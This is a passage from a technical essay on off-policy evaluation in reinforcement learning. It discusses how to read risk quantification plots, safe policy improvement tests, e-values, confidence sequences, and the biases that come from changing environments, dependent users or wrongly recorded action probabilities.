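If the lower bound at the required confidence reaches the baseline, the company can deploy the new policy. If the upper bound is below the baseline, it can reject the policy. If the baseline falls between the two bounds, it can collect more data from the current policy, try the new one on a few users, or give up because the possible gain isn't worth the trouble. Giving up may be the right choice for B at a baseline of 0.505, since even its upper bound is only 0.035 higher.

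Waiting for more data can take much longer than it first appears. A's estimate is 0.60 and its 95% bound is 0.50. Raising the bound to the baseline of 0.55 would take four times as much data if the estimate stayed the same, but a new log will give a new estimate. Even if A's true return is 0.60, a fresh log four times as large would give a high enough bound only half the time. For an 80% chance, the log would have to be about nine times as large. For CUT, the calculation that predicts the bound when choosing a cap can also forecast the bound from a larger log.

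Thomas points out that the plot also works after a company has tried the new policy on a small share of its users, or on everyone for a short time. The analyst can combine the new trajectories with the old ones and check whether to keep the new policy. On the advertising website, the clicks of a user who saw the new policy have about an eighth of the variance of a reweighted return from the old log, so one trial user is about as informative as eight old ones.

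A trial also limits the damage. If the company gives A to a tenth of its users, any gain or loss across the site is a tenth as large. The confidence that A beats the baseline stays the same, because it doesn't depend on how much is at stake. With a baseline of 0.505, A looks like a good candidate for a trial, because its estimate is high and its confidence narrowly misses 95%. For a new dosing rule in a hospital, the same numbers might be a reason to wait, since even a small trial exposes patients to the rule.

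### Tests that fix the threshold in advance

Software can decide whether to deploy a policy without a plot. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas et al.) describes a program that does this. The user chooses the baseline and the error rate δ beforehand. The program uses a fifth of the trajectories to search for one promising policy and computes that policy's lower bound from the rest. If the bound reaches the baseline, the program returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". If the bound is exact, the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline is at most δ.

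The program tests only one policy because each extra test is another chance of error. If it tested two bad policies on the same data and accepted any that passed, its error rate could be as high as 2δ. A company that compares A and B on one log has the same problem, which it can solve by testing each policy at half the permitted error rate.

Knowing the threshold in advance also helps the search. The program searches for the highest predicted return among policies predicted to pass, so it can avoid a policy like A when the required confidence is very high. When data are scarce, it can restrict the search to mixtures of the current policy and a new one, because the importance weights of these mixtures vary less. Someone reading a plot, by contrast, usually takes the proposed policy as given.

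The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits how often the program recommends a bad policy across all runs, including those where it recommends nothing. It doesn't limit the share of recommended policies that are bad. Thomas shows this with a program that answers "No Solution Found" 95% of the time, whatever the data, and otherwise recommends some policy. If the user sets the baseline higher than any policy could earn, every policy it recommends is bad. The program still meets the guarantee for a δ of 5%, because it recommends a policy only 5% of the time. Thomas later renamed the method "safe policy improvement" because the old name wrongly implied that it promised an improvement.

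"No Solution Found" also doesn't show why a policy failed. A at a baseline of 0.505, with 94.1% confidence, would get the same result as B at 0.55, with 0.7%. The automatic loop that Radi and colleagues tested on the mountain car has a related gap, because after each round it can only deploy the policy or request more data. One of their training methods imitated the current policy and could at best equal it, so a correct lower bound would never have exceeded the current return. The researchers stopped the loop after ten rounds. If the baseline had included a switching cost, the program could eventually have used an upper bound to decide when to stop.

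Thomas and other researchers later extended this design to Seldonian algorithms, which let the user define other kinds of unacceptable behavior, such as unfair predictions, and can also return "No Solution Found".

People who read a plot can respond to a near miss with a trial, and they can consider facts missing from the log, such as an approaching holiday season. But nobody can calculate how often a committee will be wrong if it deploys whenever a curve looks convincing, and a committee eager to launch may decide that 94.1% is close enough. It seems sensible to use a fixed test to decide on full deployment, and to use the plot, with an upper bound, to decide what to do when a policy fails it.

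### Can the curve serve as a probability distribution?

Neither the test nor the confidence at the baseline distinguishes a slight loss from a ruinous one. A company might prefer to multiply each possible loss by its probability. If the curve's height at each return were the probability that the policy earns more than that return, the expected gain would be the area under the curve to the right of the baseline, and the expected loss would be the area above the curve to the left of it.

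For a baseline of 0.49, the results would be as follows.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.111 | 0.00085 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.030 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |

A's expected loss is about 30 times B's, but both are tiny compared with the gains. To prefer B, a company would have to mind losing a click about 100 times as much as it likes gaining one. Looking only at the confidences of 96.5% and 99.3% would give a very different impression.

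Whether the calculation is legitimate depends on what kind of object the curve is. A confidence distribution is the collection of upper bounds described earlier, and for a t-based bound the curve is that distribution turned upside down. *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial inferences using confidence distributions* (Thornton and Xie, 2020) takes the classical definition from a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. *Confidence Distribution, the Frequentist Distribution Estimator of a Parameter* (Xie and Singh, 2013) treats a confidence distribution as an estimate that is a whole distribution instead of a single number. Tore Schweder and Nils Lid Hjort developed the theory further in a 2016 book.

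A Bayesian analysis also produces a distribution, called the posterior, by updating a prior distribution with the data. The posterior gives the probability of each possible return for someone who accepts that prior, but its intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true value at the stated rate over repeated logs. A confidence distribution needs no prior, but its intervals must have the right error rate at every confidence level.

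For a normally distributed average with a known standard error, the confidence distribution is identical to the posterior from a flat prior, which treats every return as equally plausible beforehand. The expected losses above are therefore what a Bayesian with a flat prior would calculate for A and B. Few companies would hold such a prior on reflection. Suppose the true returns of the company's earlier proposals were roughly normal, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With that as the prior, the expected return is 0.511 for A and 0.516 for B, and the probability of beating 0.49 is 70% for A and 98.6% for B. B is now better on both measures, because A's data are noisier and the company's poor record therefore lowers A's estimate more.

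*Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"* (Robert, 2012) turns this into a general objection. It argues that if a confidence distribution matches a posterior, the analyst should state and defend the prior, and if it matches none, it is incoherent as a probability distribution. The objection has force against using the curve to compute expected losses, but much less against using it as a collection of bounds, which was the curve's original purpose.

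### False confidence

Even people who agree on a flat prior can run into trouble. Satellite operators estimate the probability of a collision from noisy tracking data. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines why, beyond a certain point, noisier data lower this estimate, so that worse tracking can make a satellite appear safer. The noise spreads the possible positions over a wider area, only a small part of which would mean a collision.

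Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated two satellites passing at a distance of 1.99, where anything below 2.00 is a collision. As the noise increased, a Bayesian calculation with flat priors gave more and more confidence that the satellites would miss each other. A confidence distribution for the distance gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only about 5% of the simulated data sets. The paper concludes that confidence distributions do not have the problem seen in the Bayesian calculation.

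Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) argue in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this was too broad. They agree that the method is reliable for one-sided statements, such as "the distance is at least 2". But when the true distance was exactly 2, the same confidence distribution tended to give high confidence to the false statement that the distance was either below 1.5 or above 2.5.

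A risk quantification plot is usually read as a one-sided statement, such as "the new policy earns at least 0.49." If the bound has the right error rate, the curve of a policy that earns less than 0.49 will reach 95% confidence at 0.49 in at most 5% of logs, however noisy they are. This guarantee does not cover confidence calculated by subtracting one height from another. For example, A's curve has a height of 97.6% at 0.48 and 95.0% at 0.50. The difference is 2.6 percentage points, which seems to give 97.4% confidence that A's return differs from 0.49 by more than 0.01. But with a standard error as large as A's, this figure would be at least 87% for every possible log, even if A's return were exactly 0.49. The plot is therefore a poor tool for deciding whether two policies are practically the same.

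The expected loss lies between these cases. It adds up one-sided confidences, each with a correct error rate, but the total is not guaranteed to be close to the loss the company should expect. Balch and colleagues advise satellite operators to act on confidence regions at a chosen level instead of computed probabilities, and comparing a lower bound with a baseline is the same kind of rule.

### Expected losses from a cautious curve

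Treating the curve from an exact bound such as CUT as a probability distribution gives results that are far too pessimistic. In the example with 10,000 trajectories and a capped average of 0.50, the CUT curve would imply an expected return of 0.480. The whole curve lies below 0.49, so a company with a baseline of 0.49 would calculate that the new policy is certain to do worse.

In *Coherent frequentism*, Bickel (2009) defends using confidence levels to minimize expected loss, but only when they are close to fair betting odds. For example, 19 to 1 should be roughly fair odds that a 95% interval contains the true value. He explicitly excludes highly conservative intervals. CUT's 95% bounds are clearly highly conservative, since they made no errors in Thomas's million trials.

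For such cases, Bickel uses two sets of intervals, one correct at least as often as stated and the other at most as often. Together they give a range of confidence levels and therefore a range of expected losses. An analyst can get such a range from a lower-bound curve and a separate set of upper bounds. With 1,000 users on the advertising website, CUT with a cap of 9 gives about 20% confidence that the new policy beats the old one's 0.25 clicks, and the upper bounds give no confidence that it is worse. The confidence that the new policy is better is therefore between 20% and 100%, which is too wide to settle the decision. With 10,000 users, the range is 99.98% to 100%.

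## May the reader choose the confidence level after seeing the plot?

Thomas warned that the bounds on a risk quantification plot need not all hold at once with the confidence marked beside them. The reason he gave was multiple comparisons, meaning that every extra statement is another chance of error. On a single curve, though, those chances don't add up in the usual way, because a higher confidence level has a lower bound. If the 95% bound is no higher than the policy's true return, then neither is the 96% bound or the 99.9% bound. All the bounds at 95% confidence or above are therefore correct together for at least 95% of logs, however many of them the analyst plots. (The analyst must first remove any reversals caused by changing caps.)

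The wrong bounds are at the lower confidence levels. Suppose a t-based curve has a height of 60% at the policy's true return. Then every bound at a level below 60% is too high, and every bound at a level above 60% is correct. If the error rates are right, the height at the true return is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so on average half of the levels on the plot have wrong bounds. This is consistent with the confidence levels, since a 30% bound may be wrong for 70% of logs.

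A reader who chose 95% before seeing the plot keeps the 95% guarantee even if they change the baseline afterwards, for example because the finance department has revised the cost of switching. They would deploy a policy worse than the baseline only if its 95% lower bound exceeded its true return, which happens for at most 5% of logs. They can't change the confidence level as freely after seeing the plot.

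### When the plot sets the level

Suppose a manager will deploy a new policy whenever the plot shows at least 80% confidence at the baseline, and will report whatever confidence it shows. Suppose also that the policy earns very slightly less than the baseline, and that the bounds have exactly their stated error rates. In 1,000 logs, the curve will reach 80% at the baseline about 200 times, 97% about 30 times and 99% about 10 times. The manager deploys all 200 times. On seeing 97%, the manager reports a 3% risk of error, but the decision rule has a 20% error rate because the manager would have deployed at any confidence of 80% or more.

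*On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) describes an epidemiologist who chooses the significance level after seeing the p-value. The epidemiologist calls a drug effective at the 1% level if the p-value is 0.01 and at the 5% level if it is 0.05. If the epidemiologist would have called the drug effective at any p-value up to 0.10, the true error rate is 10%, whatever level the epidemiologist reports. On a risk quantification plot, the p-value for the claim that the new policy is no better than the baseline is one minus the curve's height at the baseline.

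Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, evaluates claims whose confidence level is chosen after seeing the data by dividing the actual error rate by the claimed one. An error then counts as 20 if the claim was made at 95% confidence and as 100 if it was made at 99%. An analyst who always claims 95% makes errors in 5% of logs at worst, for an average count of 0.05 × 20 = 1. Suppose instead that the analyst claims 99% whenever the curve reaches it, and otherwise 95%. For a policy at the baseline, 1% of logs produce an error that counts as 100 and 4% produce one that counts as 20, so the average is 1.8. The average is infinite for an analyst who always claims the exact height of the curve. It would be about 6.3 for the manager with the 80% threshold, using a plot that stops at 99.9%.

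The count matters most when a company risks more money on a more convincing plot. Suppose it can introduce a policy in one city, one country or everywhere, and would lose $20,000, $100,000 or $500,000 if the policy were no better than the current one. It accepts an expected loss of $1,000, so it requires 95% confidence for the city, 99% for the country and 99.8% for the world. Each rule is fine on its own. If the company uses all three and always picks the largest rollout the plot permits, a policy at the baseline costs it

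0.04 × $20,000 + 0.008 × $100,000 + 0.002 × $500,000 = $2,600

on average. The proportions come from Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, where the choice is between vaccinating everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. Adding more options can raise the expected loss without limit. Grünwald also considers officials who look at the data before deciding which option to put forward, and calculates an expected loss of three times the limit. (Applied strictly, the paper's decision rule would reject some of the cases counted there, and the answer would be twice the limit.)

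### A number that allows a late choice

The remedy in these papers is the *e-value*. An e-value against a claim is a number computed from the data that is never negative and that averages at most 1 over repeated data sets if the claim is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the claim. For the claim that the new policy's expected return is at most r, one e-value is

E(r) = (1 + λX₁) × (1 + λX₂) × … × (1 + λXₙ) × exp(−λnr)

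where the X's are independent importance-weighted returns and λ is a positive number that the analyst fixes before seeing them. As in the proof of the logarithmic smoothing bound, the product of the n factors averages at most exp(λnμ), where μ is the policy's true return. If μ is at most r, the last term therefore brings the average of E(r) down to 1 or less.

This e-value gives the same bound. The gambler's wealth in the betting method is also an e-value. In both cases, the curve's height at r is 1 − 1/E(r), or zero if E(r) is below 1, so an e-value of 20 corresponds to 95% confidence and an e-value of 100 to 99%.

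Now let the reader see the whole plot, choose δ for any reason at all, and deploy the policy if its e-value at the baseline, E(b), is at least 1/δ. Score each decision as 1/δ if the reader deploys and 0 otherwise. The score can never exceed E(b), because the reader deploys only when 1/δ is no larger than E(b). If the policy is in fact no better than the baseline, E(b) averages at most 1, and therefore

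average of (1/δ if the reader deploys, 0 if not) ≤ 1

When δ is fixed in advance, this guarantees, as usual, that the reader deploys such a policy with probability at most δ. It also limits Koning's count when the reader chooses δ after seeing the plot. Out of 10,000 proposals no better than the baseline, the reader might on average wrongly accept 500 at 95% confidence, or 100 at 99%, or 250 at 95% and 50 at 99%, but not 500 and 100 together. The company with three possible rollouts can choose the largest one whose possible loss is at most $1,000 × E(b). Its expected loss from a policy at the baseline is then at most $1,000, even if it thinks of the rollouts after seeing the plot.

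This doesn't give the manager's 97% the meaning the manager wants. Someone willing to deploy at any e-value of 5 or more can still accept a bad policy 20% of the time. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it is better to control expected loss anyway, since decision theory has always used it. That argument is more persuasive for a company that can put a price on its mistakes than for a hospital that has promised a particular error rate.

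Koning also considered requiring that at most 1% of claims made at 99% confidence be wrong, at most 5% of those made at 95%, and so on, even when the policy is no better than the baseline. No useful test can meet this stricter requirement. Chugg and colleagues prove that a Bayesian analysis needs no adjustment when the stakes are chosen after the fact, but its error guarantees then depend on the prior.

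The averaged guarantee requires e-values in some form. The most demanding reader always claims the smallest error rate p that the data allow, so 1/p must average at most 1, which makes it an e-value. Chugg and colleagues prove a related result, that the best tests for levels chosen afterwards must be based on e-values. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adopts the same averaged constraint but allows that there may be other ways to define validity here.

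### Cheaper versions for a short list of levels

*How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) treats an ordinary test at error rate δ as an e-value that can only be 0 or 1/δ. The same idea gives a simple rule for a company that wants to choose between just two levels. Let the e-value be 20 when an ordinary curve reaches 97.5% at the baseline, 100 when it reaches 99.375%, and 0 otherwise. For a policy at the baseline, the average is at most

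0.01875 × 20 + 0.00625 × 100 = 1

The company may then claim 95% confidence when the plot shows 97.5%, and 99% when it shows 99.375%. This fixes the rule that averaged 1.8. The company needs no new software, but it must write down the two levels before anyone sees the plot.

A reader who has only a printed plot and made no such plans can still convert its confidence levels. If p is one minus the height at the baseline, then 1/(2√p) is an e-value, because it averages 1 when p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its reciprocal, 2√p, is the converted error rate. A height of 99% becomes 80%, the manager's 97% becomes about 65%, and claiming 95% requires a height of about 99.94%. Grünwald warns that e-values made from p-values are usually weaker than ones designed directly from the data.

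### What the freedom costs

In Grünwald's example of normally distributed data with a known spread, an ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate and the e-value interval extends 2.72, so it is about 1.4 times as wide. In Koning's example, which tests whether the average of normally distributed data is 0 or 1, the ordinary 5% test rejects 0 when the data are at least 3.14 times as likely under an average of 1, while the e-value test requires them to be at least 20 times as likely.

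For a lower bound, the best e-value for 95% confidence subtracts about 2.45 standard errors, compared with the ordinary bound's 1.645. Matching the ordinary margin would take about 2.2 times as much data. Policy A's 95% bound falls from 0.500 to 0.451 and policy B's from 0.500 to 0.490. At a baseline of 0.49, A's confidence drops from 96.5% to 76% and B's from 99.3% to 95.2%. A company that fixed 95% in advance could deploy either policy and would choose A for its higher estimate, but one that wanted to choose its level after seeing the plot could claim 95% only for B.

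In the advertising example, however, the e-value bounds are no looser than the exact bounds of 2015. The table gives lower bounds for 10,000 users of the website with two advertisements, where the old policy earns 0.25 clicks and the new one 0.35. The e-value column uses a single λ of 0.017, the best value for 95% confidence.

| Confidence level | Student's t | E-value | CUT, cap of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
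| 80% | 0.337 | 0.321 | 0.294 |
| 95% | 0.324 | 0.313 | 0.283 |
| 99% | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.272 |
| 99.9% | 0.302 | 0.290 | 0.259 |

The e-value curve is higher than the CUT curve at every level shown, and it is the only one of the three whose guarantee holds when the reader chooses the level after seeing the plot. An analyst would have to choose λ from separate data, as with CUT's cap, and would probably get slightly worse bounds than those in the table. The e-value curve still seems a better default for a plot that several people will read at different levels.

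Grünwald recommends plotting 1/E for every possible value of the unknown quantity, like the upside-down graph from the betting method. He calls the result the *e-posterior* and proposes it as a replacement for confidence distributions, which can give badly wrong expected losses when the stakes depend on the data.

### Picking the best of several policies

People also choose policies after looking at the plots. Testing two policies on one log can double the error rate, and picking the best of ten by their 95% bounds can raise it to 50%. An e-value for each policy doesn't solve this, because the largest of ten e-values can average far more than 1.

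If the analyst divides the error rate among ten policies, each bound must hold at 99.5% confidence, which lowers a policy's bound on the e-value curve above from 0.313 to 0.300. For 1,000 policies, the bound would be 0.272, still above the old policy's 0.25. The bound falls slowly because the margin depends on the logarithm of δ. But with 1,000 policies, each bound must be reliable at 99.995% confidence, which rules out an ordinary bootstrap.

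It also needs a list of policies that the analyst wrote down before seeing the data. A program that searches through endless variations has no such list. When Thomas let a search pick the policy with the highest lower bound and then tested that policy on the same data, he found error rates that were "significantly too large". He compares this to a scientist who forms a hypothesis from some data and then tests it on the same data. A plot drawn from the log used to train the policy has this flaw even if it shows only one curve.

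The safe policy improvement program described earlier avoids the problem by testing a single candidate on separate data. Thomas points out that researchers studying a drug may not have that option, because they have to test many symptoms. If the search uses data from a fifth of the 10,000 users, the 95% bound from the other 8,000 is about 0.309. That is about the same as the bound from the full log after correcting for just two policies, so splitting the data seems worthwhile.

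Splitting the data leaves less for the search, which may then pick the wrong candidate. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, find this a serious weakness when improvements are small compared with the noise, because a policy that looks safe in one part of the data often fails in the other. Correcting for every candidate, however, wastes part of the error rate on policies that nobody would deploy. Each outcome also adds a bound to check, so a company that wants more returning users without higher text-message costs has two bounds to check for each policy.

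Their alternative uses the whole log both to select candidates and to compute the bounds. It limits how much any single user's record can influence the selection, an idea from research on data privacy, and then adjusts the bounds for the influence that remains. On real data about text messages from a large technology company, it detected acceptable policies up to four times as often as other approaches with the same guarantees. The method is for problems with one decision per user, so the gains may not be similar for long trajectories.

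A company that can still collect new data can plan to evaluate several candidate policies with it. *Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (2026) designs one data-collection policy for evaluating a set of new policies, with a guarantee that covers all of them at once. It assumes a *linear bandit*, in which there is one decision at a time and the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features.

A company that evaluates policies every month may care most about the share of accepted policies that are bad. In the earlier example of a research group with 1,000 proposals, about 50 of the 56 policies that passed a 95% test were bad. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues note in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) that their methods can be extended to control the expected value of this share. The guarantee holds even if all policies are evaluated on one log, where an unlucky batch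 of users can skew every test's result in the same direction.

### Redrawing the plot as data arrive

The analyst might also stop collecting data when the plot looks good. Suppose the 95% bound is just below the baseline, so the company waits for more users and redraws the plot, as in the 2015 conference paper, which has curves at 2, 5 and 6 million users. Each look at 95% confidence has a 5% chance of error, so three looks can produce a wrong deployment up to 15% of the time. Because the looks share data, the real figure is lower, about 10% for a normally distributed average and three equally spaced looks, but it keeps rising with the number of looks. Running a small trial after a near miss and redrawing the plot also counts as a second look.

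If the company knows in advance that it will look three times, it can require about 98.3% confidence each time, but this is harder to arrange when a dashboard redraws the curve every night.

Thomas and colleagues faced this problem in Daedalus, a program that repeatedly searches for a better policy, tests it and uses it to collect more data. Its guarantee applies to each round separately. The paper's error limit of 2δ over k rounds must be a misprint for kδ. The version they recommend also reuses old test data in later rounds, after those data have influenced which policies are tested. They judged the resulting bias to be small compared with the conservatism of their exact bound. In their mountain-car experiments, fewer than 0.6% of the safety decisions were errors, against a permitted 5%, and there were none in the gridworld or the advertising simulator. The advertising results came from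 only ten runs, so they provide little evidence about an error rate of a few percent.

A *confidence sequence* is a more principled solution. It is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, one after each new user, that satisfies

Pr( μ ≥ Lₜ for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

An ordinary bound holds with its stated probability at one sample size fixed in advance. The bounds in a confidence sequence hold simultaneously at all sample sizes with the stated probability, so the company can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

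The e-value used above already provides one. If the policy's return is at most r, each new user multiplies E(r) by a factor that averages at most 1, whatever has happened so far. By Ville's inequality, E(r) then has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. On the advertising website, with λ still at 0.017 and a typical mix of users, the 95% bound passes the old policy's 0.25 after about 2,200 users, and the company may check it after every user. The CUT bound with a cap of 9 needs about 4,000 users, and the company may check it only once.

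With λ fixed, though, this bound could never rise much above 0.331, however long the log became. Waudby-Smith and colleagues use the betting version instead and let the gambler's stake change over time. For importance-weighted rewards, their suggested stake for user t is

λₜ = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (V × t × ln(1 + t)) )

where V is an estimate of the variance from earlier users, and the stake has an upper limit as before. The stake shrinks as the log grows, so the bound can keep approaching the true value. The policy that collects the data may itself be learning.

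The suggested stake depends on δ, so a company that wants to choose its confidence level later has to fix one value of δ, such as 0.05, in the stake formula for the whole curve. It can then choose both when to stop and which level to claim, because the e-value at the moment of stopping still averages at most 1 for a policy that is no better than the baseline. It can't go back to an earlier plot where the curve was higher and claim the level that plot allowed, because the highest e-value so far has no such limit on its average. If the company fixes the level in advance, it can keep the highest bound so far, because all the bounds in the sequence hold simultaneously at that level.

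Waudby-Smith and colleagues use the term "gated deployment" for switching policies as soon as the lower bound passes the current policy's performance. Their work builds on *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), whose sequences were not much wider in tests than existing intervals that are valid at only one sample size. Both papers deal with one decision per user. The e-value argument also covers whole trajectories if they are independent and the analyst counts each as one observation, but with many decisions per trajectory, the importance weights vary so much that the bound may be of little use.

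In 2026, Bongers, at the Dutch research institute CWI, described a method for sequential decisions that produces *asymptotic* confidence sequences. Like the t-based bound, these are only approximately valid and need a reasonably large log. In a gridworld example, ordinary intervals missed the new policy's true value at several sample sizes. Over many repetitions, the proportion of runs in which the confidence sequence had missed it at least once stayed within the permitted error rate. The full paper was still in progress, and a single gridworld is weak evidence. Until there is more, a company with long trajectories that wants to redraw its plot would do better to choose a few times to do so in advance and divide the error rate among them.

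## Which errors can move the whole curve without showing on it?

The confidence levels on a risk quantification plot account only for sampling error, the chance variation in which users were in the log. If anything else distorts the importance-weighted returns, the whole curve can shift and look just as smooth and steep as before.

A larger log makes this problem worse. Suppose a fault in the records adds 0.03 to policy B's estimate on average. B's standard error is 0.012, so the 95% bound is too high in 79% of logs. With four times as much data, the margin between the estimate and the bound halves, but the fault still adds 0.03, so the bound is too high in 99.95% of logs.

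| Problem | Effect on the curve | Can the analyst detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment changes | Too high if the new policy's performance is falling, too low if it is rising | Only changes during the log |
| Trajectories depend on one another | Too steep, so the bounds at high confidence are too high | Often |
| The recorded action probabilities are too low | Too high | Usually |
| Something unrecorded influenced past actions | Too high or too low | Not from the log |
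| The old policy never took some actions | Too low, if no return is negative | Yes, by comparing the policies |
| Some records are false | Too high or too low | Sometimes |
| The reward omits something important | Correct, but for the wrong quantity | Not from the log |

### A changing environment

Thomas's methods assume that the environment responds to each action in the same way throughout the log and after deployment, and he calls this assumption their primary drawback. It can fail if a robot's parts have worn since the data were collected. It can also fail if bacteria have become resistant to a drug, in which case the old records will make the drug look better than it now is.

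Suppose that, on the website with two advertisements, the click rate for B falls steadily from 30% to 10% while the company collects its log of 10,000 users. The rate still averages 20%, so the plot is almost the same as before, with an estimate of 0.35 for the new policy, 0.25 for the old one and very high confidence at the baseline. But by the end of the log, users click on A and B equally often, so either policy would earn 0.20.

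The analyst can look for such a trend by evaluating the new policy separately on each half of the log. In this example, the estimates would be about 0.425 and 0.275, nearly five standard errors apart. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues made a similar comparison using three years of data from an Adobe customer's website. Orders per visit differed between the first 500 days and the next 500 by more than chance would plausibly explain (p < 0.005). They evaluated the policy that had produced the data, so every importance weight was 1 and reweighting could not have caused the difference. Performance had risen over the three years, so predictions from the old data would have tended to be too low.

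They also suggest plotting the data's autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles earlier ones. The autocorrelation falls to zero quickly in a stable environment and slowly in a changing one. Neither check can detect a change that happens after the log ends, such as one caused by a news story about the product.

Some changes can make the plot wrong without changing which policy is better. If both click rates halve after the log ends, the curve and the baseline will both be far too high, but switching will still be right because the new policy will earn 0.175 and the old one 0.125.

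### Forecasting performance instead of averaging it

The 2017 paper treats the importance-weighted returns as a time series and forecasts the next value with ARIMA, a standard family of forecasting models. In a mountain-car simulation where the car lost power through wear, the typical forecasting error was 17, compared with 68 for a plain average of past values. On data from three companies' websites, forecasting halved the error where conditions had changed most, reduced it by about 14% where they had changed mildly, and made no difference where they had hardly changed. The paper gives no theoretical guarantee, and its forecasts have no confidence bounds, so an analyst can't draw a curve from them.

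Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) add the bounds in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. They assume that outside causes drive the change and that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, such as a combination of regular waves. They fit the trend to the weighted returns and extend it into the future. To measure the uncertainty, they randomly flip the signs of the differences between the data and the trend, refit the trend, and repeat this many times.

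The current policy's future performance is unknown too, so the program compares a lower bound for the new policy with an upper bound for the current one, each at half the permitted error rate. On a risk quantification plot, an upper bound on the current policy's future performance would replace the vertical line for its past performance.

They tested the method on a simulated recommendation system in which users' interests changed with the seasons. The permitted error rate was 5%.

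| Speed of change | Worse policy chosen, ignoring change | Worse policy chosen, forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Ignoring change was most dangerous when change was slow. Faster change made the returns vary more, which widened the margins, so the program kept the current policy more often. When nothing was changing, the average improvement with forecasting was about a quarter smaller than with the ordinary method.

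The forecasting bounds are approximate, and they can fail badly if performance jumps instead of drifting. Chandak and colleagues suggest using goodness-of-fit tests to check whether a smooth trend describes the past data, but a good fit doesn't rule out a later jump.

A policy can also cause the change itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that earns 8 for a task if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out its motors and reduces what it can earn on later days. If the old policy mostly walked, the log shows little wear, and an ordinary evaluation will overrate a policy that runs. The paper's method uses importance weights twice, to estimate both what the new policy would have earned and how its actions would have affected the next day's performance. It assumes that performance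 always responds to the policy's actions in the same way. In four simulated problems, its forecasts, which again came without bounds, were often much more accurate than those of earlier methods, although they sometimes varied a lot when change was fast.

Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* that existing estimators that reuse old data can be too biased to give a valid confidence interval. Their alternative uses a regression model to incorporate the old data.

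Seasonal patterns are easier to handle because the log may already contain them. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, predict a policy's value on a future date by reweighting records from similar dates, such as the same day of the week or the same season. A reward model adjusts for other differences between the dates, and the estimate is unbiased if the model gets those differences right. The method handles one decision at a time and needs similar dates in the log. It also reweights only part of the data. If only one record in twelve comes from the right month, the margin of an ordinary bound would be about 3.5 times as wide as with the full log.

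### Users who affect one another

The CUT inequality requires independent trajectories. Dependence between them usually leaves the average about right but makes it vary more from log to log than the formula allows, so the curve is too steep.

For example, suppose a fault enters every user in the log twice, so that 10,000 records cover only 5,000 users. The bounds would then be too high more often than they should be, by a larger factor at higher confidence levels. A t-based 95% bound would be too high in about 12% of logs instead of 5%, and a 99.9% bound in about 1.4% instead of 0.1%.

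Treating each visit as a separate trajectory has a similar effect when people come back. Theocharous and colleagues avoid this by treating users, not visits, as independent, but the problem remains if one person uses several devices and the website counts each device as a new user.

Shared events, such as a holiday or a slow server, can do more harm than duplicates. If 500 users arrive each day and the weighted returns of any two users on the same day have a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the average is about six times what independence implies, and the t-based 95% bound is too high in about a quarter of logs. The analyst can detect this by checking whether daily averages vary more than they would if users were independent. A simple remedy is to treat each day's average as a single observation, though a 20-day log then has only 20 observations.

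Users can also compete for limited space or stock after deployment. Theocharous and colleagues give the examples of a theme park that sends everyone to the same attraction and a shop that offers everyone the same deal until it runs out of stock. If the old policy recommended that attraction to only a few visitors, the log records how much they enjoyed it without the crowd. The curve for a new policy that sends everyone there will therefore be too high, and the error can't be detected from the log.

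### Wrongly recorded action probabilities

The probability of each past action under the old policy is in the denominator of the importance weight, so recording that probability too low makes the weight too large.

Suppose the website's software originally chose among three advertisements, showing A with probability 0.6, B with 0.2 and C with 0.2. The company then withdrew C, and whenever the software picks C, it now draws again until it gets A or B. The true probabilities are now 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, but the log still records 0.6 and 0.2. Each visit inflates the weight by a factor of 1.25, whichever advertisement the user sees. After two visits, every weight is about 1.56 times too large.

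| Policy | True clicks per user | Average estimate from the faulty log |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (B 25% of the time) | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| New policy (B 75% of the time) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Another new policy (B 5% of the time) | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The company counts the current policy's clicks directly, so the baseline is still 0.25. The policy that shows B only 5% of the time is worse than the current one, but with 10,000 users its t-based 95% lower bound would be about 0.314, and the confidence that it at least matches the baseline would be practically 100%. With 20 visits per user, the weights would be about 87 times too large.

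This particular fault is easy to find. Advertisement A makes up 75% of the log, although its recorded probability is 60%. The importance weights should average about 1 when the old policy can take every action the new one would, but here they average 1.56. The fault might also be visible on the plot, because the CWPDIS estimate divides by the sum of the weights, which cancels the error. For the policy that shows B 75% of the time, that estimate would be about 0.35, well to the left of a 95% lower bound of about 0.51. A high-confidence lower bound far above the point estimate is a reason to check the records.

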